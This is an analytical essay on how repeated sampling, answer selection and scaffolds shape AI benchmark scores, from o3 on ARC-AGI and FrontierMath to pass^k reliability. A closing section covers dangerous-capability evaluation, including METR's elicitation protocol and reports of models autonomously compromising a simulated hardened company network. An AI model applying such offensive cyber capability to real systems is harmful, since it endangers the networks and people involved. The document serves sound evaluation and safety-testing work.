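In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3 with a record score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, tested the preview with two sample budgets that OpenAI had chosen. Its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), gives the results on 100 private puzzles.

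| Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens in total | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computing went into more samples rather than longer reasoning. The larger run cost about $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 per additional percentage point. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. It did not explain how o3 turned 1,024 samples into an answer.

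At the time, a large ensemble of low-compute entries from the competition site Kaggle could score 81% on a different private set. The o3 preview therefore looked worse than the ensemble when o3 used six samples and better when it used 1,024.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed this was a different model from the preview. The released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder. Both scores were lower than the preview's December result.

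*Nobody's Perfect* quotes ARC Prize as saying that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested, and that OpenAI had tuned the public model for chat and product use. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. Because of these differences, we can't tell how much of the drop from 76% to 53% came from the model and how much from the computing budget. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 has since risen to 99%, and the best on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, is 96%, according to Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini*.

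Much the same happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%, and OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said the company had used "aggressive test-time settings". The released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems. The benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290 in the meantime, but that probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the original 180 problems, the released o3 would have scored only 16% on the original set. The rest of the gap must come from the model, the scaffold, the computing budget or luck, and OpenAI did not publish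 enough to separate their effects.

### Products that make several attempts internally

Since 2025, developers have also sold scaffolds as part of their products. Google's Deep Think generates several solutions in parallel. The "Heavy" version of xAI's Grok 4 uses multiple agents to work on a problem and costs $300 a month, compared with $30 for the regular version, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's Pro models use extra computing for each answer.

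Suppose a product runs its model four times on each question and returns one answer. A tester sees only that answer, so the result looks like a single-sample score. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of being correct, at least one of the four is correct 87% of the time. A selector with 50% efficiency captures half of that gain, which would raise the product's score from 40% to about 64%. A competing product that makes one attempt with a model that is right 50% of the time would score lower, although its model is better.

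The same technique can count as a scaffold in one company's results and as part of the model in another's. Beebom compared Anthropic's parallel attempts on SWE-bench to Deep Think. Anthropic reported those results separately from its single-attempt scores, but a Deep Think result has the parallel work built in.

Outsiders can measure how long a product takes to answer and what it costs, but they can't tell from either how many attempts it made. A slow, expensive answer may come from ten short attempts or one very long one. Only the developer can run the underlying model by itself and publish the score.

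Someone choosing a product can reasonably test Grok Heavy as sold and compare it with other products on accuracy, price and speed. But the result is not evidence that xAI has trained a better model than a company whose product makes only one attempt.

Testers also need to know which version of each model they are comparing. *Nobody's Perfect* reports that Meta promoted benchmark scores from one version of a model but offered developers a different one.

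### One scaffold for every model

The simplest remedy is for one team to test every model with the same software. Ficek and colleagues did this for their single-sample comparison instead of copying other developers' scores. In their tests, gpt-oss-120b averaged about 244 points on IOI 2025 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 about 223. With the scaffolds that NVIDIA's researchers had built for them, the two models had scored 446.75 and 439.28, both enough for a gold medal. The gold-medal scores are therefore poor measures of what the models can do in one attempt.

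Independent testing can also show how much a new release improves on earlier models. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* combined Epoch AI's own test results with MathArena's on several mathematics contests. Grok 4 averaged 88%, compared with 85% for the previous leaders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini (high). Epoch AI called this a small step forward.

But a common scaffold may not be neutral. Nano-CC beat Ultra-CC after one round of GenCorrect even though both used the same software. A scaffold can also favor the model it was developed with, for example if another model was trained to use different tools or works better with a different prompt. And one scaffold gives only one point of comparison, which doesn't show whether the ranking would change with more computing.

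Testing models with several scaffolds helps with comparison. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that varied the model, the scaffold and the benchmark in the same testing system. The project made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. In most comparisons, a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy, so choosing the highest setting for every model would not necessarily have shown each at its best. Researchers at Microsoft took a related approach in *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), testing models with repeated independent attempts and with sequential attempts in which the model received feedback on its wrong answers.

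### Each developer's best scaffold

Another option is to let each developer use the setup that works best for its model. This avoids penalizing a model for an unsuitable prompt and shows the best result anyone has achieved with each model.

xAI did something like this in August 2026, when it compared Grok 4.6 with rival models on ten benchmarks. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* quotes xAI's footnote, which states that the rivals' scores are the best self-reported or publicly available ones. Rivals had the best score in seven of the ten rows, so the method did not simply flatter xAI. But the best public score for one model may come from a large budget and an elaborate scaffold, while nobody has tried as hard with another.

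Developers also know their own models better than anyone else. On τ²-bench, a test of customer service tasks, Anthropic added instructions aimed at Claude's known failure modes. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command-line terminal, it ran Claude with a newer version of the standard scaffold than the one used for Gemini's scores. Anthropic disclosed both choices, and neither is improper, but a rival's model might also have gained a few points from a similar effort.

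A difference of a few points can determine how the leading models rank. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week in February 2026. Lambert writes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that the differences between their headline scores were tiny and were no help in deciding which model to use.

### Plotting scores against cost

A curve of score against cost is more informative than any single score because it shows how the ranking of systems changes with the budget. In an invented example, system A scores 70% for $1 per task, B scores 75% for $3, and C scores 72% for $5. B scores higher than C and is cheaper, so there is no reason to choose C. The choice between A and B depends on whether five more points are worth another $2 per task. A and B are on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on both measures.

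Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued for this method in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They compared elaborate programming agents with simple baselines on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. One baseline ran the model again at a slightly higher temperature whenever its program failed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best agent, while one of the elaborate agents cost more than 50 times as much, a difference that a ranking by accuracy alone would not show.

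ARC Prize made efficiency a required part of its results after testing the o3 preview. Its 2025 comparison of reasoning models, *Which AI reasoning model is best*, found no single winner. It recommended o3 to people who cared most about accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Flash to those who wanted a balance of accuracy and cost. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, also publishes its overall score next to the cost and time per task and the total cost of running the tests, as its *Grok 3 Reasoning* shows.

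These charts are easy to misread because they often have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step multiplies the computing by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* argues that many people became too excited about o1 and o3 because they misunderstood such charts. The o3 preview gained about 5 points for every tenfold increase in samples, which looks like steady progress on the chart, but the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560.

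Prices are also an unstable measure of how much computing a model used. ARC Prize revised its cost estimates for the o3 preview twice because OpenAI had not set a price for it. In its current results, three of the four costs work out to $80 per million tokens. The fourth, for six samples on a set of public puzzles, is about $600 per million, apparently because nobody updated it. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because ARC Prize also published token counts.

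### Disclosure and its limits

The developers in these cases disclosed different things.

| Result | Number of samples | Selection method | Total computing or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 on AIME 2024 | 1, 64 and 1,000 | Vote or learned score | Not disclosed |
| Grok 3 on AIME 2025 | 1 and 64 | Vote | Not disclosed |
| Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench | 1 and "multiple" | Existing tests, then a scoring model | Not disclosed for parallel attempts |
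| o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1 | 6 and 1,024 | Not disclosed | Disclosed |
| o3 on FrontierMath, December 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

OpenAI also disclosed very little about its entry in the 2025 informatics olympiad, so nobody outside the company can explain its lead over GenCluster. The entry scored 533.29 points, about 87 more than GenCluster on the same problems, according to Samadi and colleagues. GenCluster scored higher on one of the six problems, 87.66 to 75.29.

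Disclosure alone doesn't make two scores comparable. xAI stated that Grok 3's 93.3% came from 64 votes, but readers had no 64-vote score for o3-mini. xAI had also published Grok 3's single-sample score, which made the dispute easier to judge. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 is a better example for other developers because it gives the settings and the selection rule behind the model's mathematical olympiad score.

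To be comparable with a score from another laboratory, a result should state:

- the exact version of the model, and whether it is the one the public can use
- the version of the test, the number of problems and any that the developer left out
- the number of samples per problem, including attempts inside a product if the developer knows it
- how the system chose its answer, how many answers it could submit and what feedback it received
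- the reasoning setting, token limit, tools and any additions to the prompt
- the total tokens, time and cost, with the prices used
- the single-sample score on the same problems, with the number of runs and the spread between them
- who ran the rival models, and under which of these settings

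## Does a selected score show what the model itself can do?

A laboratory could disclose every one of these settings, and its score would still belong to a system. People who treat the score as evidence about the model usually reason in three steps:

1. The system submitted a correct solution to a problem.
2. The model wrote that solution.
3. Therefore the model can solve problems of that kind.

A selected score does not always show what the model itself can do. An IOI score can combine subtasks solved by different programs, so the model may never have written a program that would earn that score on its own. A score may also come from a system with several models, as OpenAI's did at the 2025 ICPC.

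Even if one model wrote the whole solution, whether the model itself can solve the problem also depends on how often it writes such solutions, whether anyone can tell them from the wrong ones, and how much help it had. Suppose someone opens a four-digit lock by trying the 10,000 possible combinations one by one. They can open the lock, but they didn't know the combination and found it only because the lock opened. If they had to submit a single combination without trying it on the lock, their chance of being right would be 0.01%.

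Even rare success can show that a model is far better than chance, if there are enough possible answers. There are about 10^500 ways to fill a program of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Even if 10^100 of them were correct, random typing would need about 10^400 attempts to find one. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has done nearly all of the narrowing, and the checker only has to pick out the correct program from those 10,000. On an AIME problem, by contrast, a random guess is right once in 1,000 attempts, so a model that is right once in 10,000 does worse than chance.

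Help affects what a score shows about a model because it can supply the hard part of a solution. If a prompt names the technique a problem requires, a correct answer shows that the model can use the technique, but not that it would have thought of it. Programs from the later rounds of GenCorrect show what a model can do when an official grader scores its earlier attempts. Most programmers don't have such a grader at work.

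A claim about what a model can do covers a kind of problem, but the evidence for it may be a single problem. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. By that definition, one failed item does not show that the model lacks a capability, since the cause might be an unlucky sample or an ambiguous question, and the same caution applies to one success.

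### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons of humans with machines should use the same distinction.

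Researchers can often tell whether an ability is missing or just hidden by removing whatever might be hiding it. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when they watch puppet shows, which require no motor control, they stare longer at objects that float without support. Apparently they do know that things fall, but their poor motor control had hidden that knowledge.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak English, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

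Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the 2025 mathematical olympiad resemble the case of the babies. The model did much better once a scaffold let it keep working after it had used up its reasoning tokens. The token limit had probably hidden part of what the model could do, although the scaffold also supplied a procedure that people had designed.

Firestone also warns of the opposite mistake, since two systems can perform equally well for different reasons. But the distinction between performance and competence doesn't determine how much help a fair test may give. A prompt that contains the answer removes every obstacle, but a correct response to it shows nothing about competence.

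### Success when the model tries

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) offers a definition that accounts for luck and for answers that are right by coincidence. Roughly, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. The conditions include the prompt and the sampling settings. A model "tries" if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which implies nothing about intentions.

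One proposed test is whether the output changes when the problem changes in a relevant way and stays the same when the change is irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question to ask for "the sum of" the numbers should not. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything gets the original question right but fails the first part of the test.

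Capability also requires reliability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could in principle produce any text a language model can, including a perfect olympiad proof, but almost nobody would say it can prove theorems.

On one view, the model is the trained network, and the sampling procedure and other scaffolding are conditions of the test. But when scaffolding becomes especially complex, on the same view, it makes more sense to say that it has created a new model.

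### One success in 10,000, and nine in ten

The table applies both accounts to three cases. In the first, the system samples until a perfect checker accepts a candidate. In the other two, it submits one sample.

| Success rate per sample | Chance of a correct submission | Competence and performance | Reliable success when trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, with a perfect checker | 63% with 10,000 samples, 99% with 50,000 | The checker adds nothing to the model's competence | Reliable only if the sampling and checking count as conditions of the test |
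| 1 in 10,000, with no checker | 0.01% | The same competence as with the checker | Not reliable in these conditions |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | Good evidence of competence, with occasional slips | Capable, if 90% is reliable enough |

The first two rows describe the same model. If competence is a property of the model, adding a checker cannot create it, so the system must account for the difference between 99% and 0.01%.

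Harding and Sharadin's account is less clear about the first case. A loop that draws samples and runs a checker is very simple software, so it might count as a condition of the test, like the prompt, in which case the model would have the capability. But with a perfect checker and unlimited time, UNIFORM would also submit a correct answer to every problem, and its answers would change whenever the problem changed. To avoid crediting UNIFORM with almost every ability, a tester has to look at the samples before selection. UNIFORM's samples have nothing to do with the problem. A language model's samples usually do, so the model is trying, but it fails 9,999 times out of 10,000.

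In the first case, it seems most sensible to conclude that the system can solve the problem but the model, on this evidence, cannot. That conclusion could change if another prompt or setting made success common. In the earlier example, where a model chose an unsuitable strategy in 95% of its samples, naming the right strategy in the prompt might raise the success rate from 0.5% to 10%. If no prompt or setting helps, the case looks more like the Nim example.

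A single success also gives little information about the true rate. For one success in 10,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. A laboratory that repeated the experiment might need hundreds of thousands of samples to find a second correct answer.

Nine successes in ten attempts are much better evidence, but they are compatible with success rates from 56% to 99.7%. The model could also have memorised solutions it saw in training, like the man Harding and Sharadin describe who seems able to detect forged vases but has memorised which ones are forged. Testing the model on new problems can rule this out.

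Whether a 90% success rate counts as reliable depends on the task. It is very good for a hard contest problem but poor for adding up a company's payroll.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers also disagree about what rare successes show in reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues count a problem as solvable by a model if any of k samples solves it. By that standard, the original models they tested usually overtook their trained versions when k was large. They concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

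Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 1% to 60%. With 256 samples, the original model already had a 92% chance of at least one success, so pass@256 can rise by only 8 points. If the success rate on another problem falls from 1% to zero, pass@256 on that problem drops by 92 points. The measure therefore weights the loss far more heavily than the gain, although most users would be happy with the trade.

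Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models solved few problems that the original models did not. On AIME 2024, an original model solved 23 of the 30 problems with repeated sampling. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a group of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved 20, only one of which its original model had not solved.

They also measured how likely the original model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these resembled solutions the original model already tended to write. This is weak evidence because the test used only two problems.

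The third comes from a different kind of training, where a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained this way beat the original at every number of samples they tried. NVIDIA's Nano-CC fits this pattern, because its single-sample score on the IOI 2025 problems rose far more from imitating a stronger model than from reinforcement learning. Its best results from 200 samples also improved, but that gain covers both stages of training together, so it isn't evidence against Yue and colleagues.

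Their results are more mixed than their conclusion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | One sample | At least one of 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, the single-sample score had more than doubled, while coverage had fallen by only about seven problems out of 821. Three of the five other training algorithms tested produced models that slightly beat the original at 256 samples. On 500 problems from MATH, the models from all six algorithms beat the original at 256 samples, by at most six problems. So early training roughly preserved coverage, and the clear loss came later.

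That later loss may come more from the small training set than from reinforcement learning in general. Between steps 150 and 450, the single-sample score rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on the test problems, which suggests the model was increasingly fitting the 2,000 problems it was trained on.

### Objections to the reversal

One objection is that the original models reached some answers by guessing. Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out on AIME 2024 by removing problems that the model occasionally got right when asked to answer without any reasoning. The original model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18 problems. They then read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest of these. The original model had a sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. These numbers are small,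 but the reversal also appeared in programming, where guessing is practically impossible.

A related objection is that a correct final answer can come from bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. It argues that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. However, CoT-Pass@K depends on someone judging the reasoning correctly, which ordinary pass@k does not require.

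It is also unclear what much longer or better training would do. When Yue and colleagues trained the model with 32 attempts per problem instead of eight, its coverage improved slightly, but the original model still had higher coverage at large k. They leave open whether training on a larger scale could reverse this. Raising the trained model's temperature to make its samples as varied as the original's did not close the gap either, so a loss of variety explains only part of it.

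Newer work disputes the claim that the original model sets an upper limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the problems a model practises on as it improves, can take the model beyond the original. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe had already shown in experiments with Qwen3 that the reversal doesn't always occur within 128 samples.

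Part of the dispute is about how to define a capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for a model's chance of solving a problem. Below the lower one, success is practically impossible, and above the higher one, the model has a stable capability. Problems in between are the frontier of what the model is learning. If the higher threshold is 50%, training that raises a success rate from 1% to 60% has created a capability, but if any success in 256 samples counts, the model probably had that capability before training.

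Changing the definition doesn't settle whether training can make a practically impossible problem solvable. This is hard to test because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. An ability that seems new after training might have existed before, but been too rare to appear in the samples.

### At least one success, or every attempt

Coverage measures whether any of several attempts succeeds, so it reflects the best a model can do. Reliability is how consistently the model succeeds, and it is measured by pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If a model succeeds 90% of the time, ten independent attempts will almost certainly include a success, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 35%.

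Even a model that solves a problem in nearly every run can fail at least once over many runs. On the opening problem of the Codeforces contest described earlier, o3 succeeded in 99.5% of its runs. At that rate, it would have about a 60% chance of succeeding in 100 runs in a row.

If c of N samples are correct, the usual estimate of pass^k is

C(c, k) / C(N, k)

which is the share of all groups of k samples that contain no wrong one. Suppose five of six samples are correct and k is 4. There are 15 possible groups of four, and five of them leave out the wrong sample, so pass^4 is 33%. On the same six samples, pass@4 is 100%, because any group of four includes at least three correct ones.

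*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations that test the same skill at about the same difficulty. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

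The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right scores 33% for that family. The table shows the results for the five best models and the weakest of the 18.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of 4 | All 4 | All 16 in a family |
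|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five score 96% to 98% on one attempt and average 86% on the strictest measure. If a model had a 97.8% chance of success on every question, independently each time, it would answer a question correctly 16 times in a row only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does so 92.4% of the time because its failures are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Three extra attempts raise its score by only 0.1 points, so repeated sampling would hardly help it.

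Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, because in nearly every family at least one of 16 answers is correct. This is a weak standard, since a model can meet it by solving only one question out of four. But they also estimate that about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions where its answers varied.

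However, these fixed failures are often narrow. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The models failed that question in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three in 11 of 324 attempts combined. These models seem able to do this kind of spatial reasoning, but they don't do it reliably.

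### What more reasoning and refusals change

More reasoning raised scores on the strictest measure much more than it raised the chance of succeeding at least once. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on the strictest measure at its low setting and 67.6% at its highest, while its chance of at least one success per family stayed close to 100%. The benefit also depended on the task. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about images. Longer reasoning may not help much when a model has misread the image.

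The exam score also depends on whether the model tries to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its attempts, and Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures. Treating refusals and other missing answers as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a tester should discard refusals because they give no evidence of whether the model succeeds when it tries, but a user who needs an answer would count them as failures.

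In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a riddle or accepted a false premise, overlooking the detail that had changed. These outputs may also fail the test for trying, since a relevant change to the question left the answer the same. But discarding too many such cases would make the definition meaningless, because a model could then "have" an ability that it almost never uses when asked. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any capability that the model tries to use on only a narrow range of questions.

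These scores understate how reliable the models are on everyday questions. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in their test group had failed it, although most of the models in the final comparison came out later. The scores also don't show that people are more reliable. Each person answered an original question once, and 90.8% of those answers were correct on the final set. If errors were independent at that rate, a person would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. People's mistakes probably cluster on certain questions too, but nobody measured how consistent people are.

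### The evidence each claim needs

"The system can", "the model can" and "the model reliably does" are different claims, and a contest result supports them to different degrees.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The system can solve this problem | One correct submission, with the sampling budget, selector and submission limit |
| The model can solve problems of this kind | A single-sample success rate well above guessing on several new problems, with sound solutions and no feedback from the official grader |
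| The model reliably solves problems of this kind | Very few failures over many repeated attempts and varied versions of the problems |

The first claim is the easiest to support because it is only about what is possible. The third requires far more testing. A tester needs 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a model solves a problem at least 90% of the time, and about 300 in a row to show that it does so at least 99% of the time. Claude Opus 5's 24 correct solutions to the 2026 olympiad problems are strong evidence that the model can solve such problems, but too few to establish even 90% reliability.

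People are most likely to disagree about the second claim, because it depends on how high a success rate must be before we say a model "can" solve a problem. On one hard Codeforces problem, o3 succeeded in about one run in 20. A system with 50 submissions would very probably solve that problem, but the model doesn't solve it reliably. A laboratory that drew thousands of samples for a contest could help by publishing the share that were correct on each problem, as OpenAI did for some of o3's Codeforces results.

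## Which scores should safety decisions rest on?

A developer can make a model look better than it is in a contest by reporting the best of thousands of attempts. In a safety test, though, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. If a tester runs a model once with a plain scaffold and it fails at a harmful task, the developer may release the model, although a determined user with a better scaffold might succeed on the fiftieth attempt.

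Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get the best performance out of a model. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on Anthropic's release of that model in 2024, warned that outside evaluators with shallow access could miss dangerous capabilities that users would later find, because users have much more time and can try techniques invented after the test.

### From 2% to 98%

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, but a user who makes 200 independent attempts has a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of at least one success.

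The 98% figure applies only if the user can recognise a success and failures have no consequences. The table shows how much these conditions matter.

| Situation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 2% |
| 200 attempts, failures cost nothing, success is obvious | 98% |
| The user can afford only 20 attempts | 33% |
| Each failure has a 1% chance of ending the effort | 67% |
| Each failure has a 10% chance of ending the effort | 17% |
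| The user must act on one of 200 answers and cannot tell which are right | 2% |
| The same, with a check that accepts all right answers and 10% of wrong ones | 17% |

A failure might end the effort because a security team notices it and locks the attacker out. If p is the chance of success per attempt and d is the chance that a failure ends the effort, the chance of ever succeeding is at most

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

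With p = 2% and d = 10%, the formula gives 17%, however many attempts the attacker could make. It has the same form as the formula for the ceiling of a system with an unreliable verifier, which is why the last row of the table is also 17%.

The calculation also requires a 2% chance on the particular task the user cares about, not just a 2% average over easy and hard tasks.

### Matching the attempts to the situation

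A safety test should therefore allow about as many attempts as people would have in the situation it represents, and choose among the results about as well as they could. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for AI developers, applies this to misuse. It recommends pass@n (also called pass@k) where that fits the threat, as in programming. For other tasks, it suggests either many attempts or a weaker method, such as a majority vote.

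| Question | Attempts | Who selects | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could someone working in private get a harmful program that works? | As many as that person could afford | The user, by running the programs | pass@k, as an upper bound |
| Could the model break into a network with active defenders? | Until the defenders stop it | Nobody, since each attempt acts on the network | Success rate before detection |
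| Can a company let the model work unsupervised? | One per task | Nobody | Single-attempt rate or pass^k |

When a model has to be dependable, the same arithmetic applies to its mistakes. A model that makes a harmful mistake in 2% of tasks has a 98% chance of making at least one in 200 tasks. A pass@200 score would not show this risk.

### How evaluators look for an upper bound

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, published an example protocol in 2024 for measuring the risk from autonomous models. The tester improves the prompts, scaffold and training on one set of tasks, then measures the model on another. This elicitation is sufficient if another team could not quickly and predictably raise the score. The computing budget for each task should be at least twice the cost of the human labour the model would replace, which is $1,600 for an eight-hour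 task and an engineer paid $100 an hour.

In separate guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) advises testers to use the best-performing version of the model and scaffold. It also advises them to sort failures into "spurious" ones, which are easy to fix, and real ones, which have no obvious fix.

METR's scoring method averages repeated runs instead of taking the best. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take people. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and tasks at each higher level take four times as long as those at the level below. If L is the sum of the average success rates at all levels, the model's time horizon in hours is 4^L / 60.

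Suppose a model succeeds in 100% of attempts at level 0, 90% at level 1, 60% at level 2 and 20% at level 3. Level 3 tasks take people about one to four hours. L is 2.7, so the time horizon is 42 minutes. Now suppose that the tasks within each level are equally hard for the model, and the tester counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. L rises to 3.9 and the horizon to 3.7 hours.

In 2024 METR thought a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. The invented model's horizon is below that limit on average and far above it with ten attempts. METR called the limit very conservative and instructed testers in its protocol to adjust scores for later elicitation, so it had left some room for this difference. Leading models have long since passed the one-hour limit.

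The protocol also accounts for chance. If a decision requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval includes the threshold, the tester must either rerun all the tasks or treat the model as above the threshold.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation, and their tests must match both what realistic misusers could draw out of the model and how the developer expects people to use it. This is much the same as matching the attempts to the situation, except that developers decide how many attempts to make.

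Developers also write safety frameworks, in which they name in advance the capabilities that would require stronger precautions. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test for such capabilities. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. The novices have to recognise good answers themselves, so the test includes a realistic selector.

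Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by being able to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The definition contains no success rate, number of attempts or cost, so one success in 10,000 expensive runs could arguably meet it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a developer can take precautions without first settling exactly how often a model must succeed.

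Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on the model's cyber capabilities, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 narrow challenges at least once. In a separate set of longer scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these two scores come from different tasks, they don't show how much repeated attempts helped. Reporting both the share of tasks solved at least once and the average success rate for every set of tasks would show this.

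### The UK's Zero Energy test

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes a cyber test and gives unusually clear information about runs, costs and conditions. AISI built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and gave the models no human help.

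GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving out a run is reasonable when the model didn't cause it to stop, and counting this one as a failure would still give GPT-6 Astra a 92% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

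*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline come from the fastest of 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median is a better guide to how much time and money another run would need.

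Twelve successes in 12 runs show with 95% confidence that the success rate under these conditions is at least 78%. Someone who repeated the test would seldom need more than two attempts to succeed, so it hardly matters here whether the tester reports the average or the best result.

Failures are much weaker evidence than successes. A model that fails 12 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 22%. If its true rate were 5%, it would fail all 12 runs more than half the time, but it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts.

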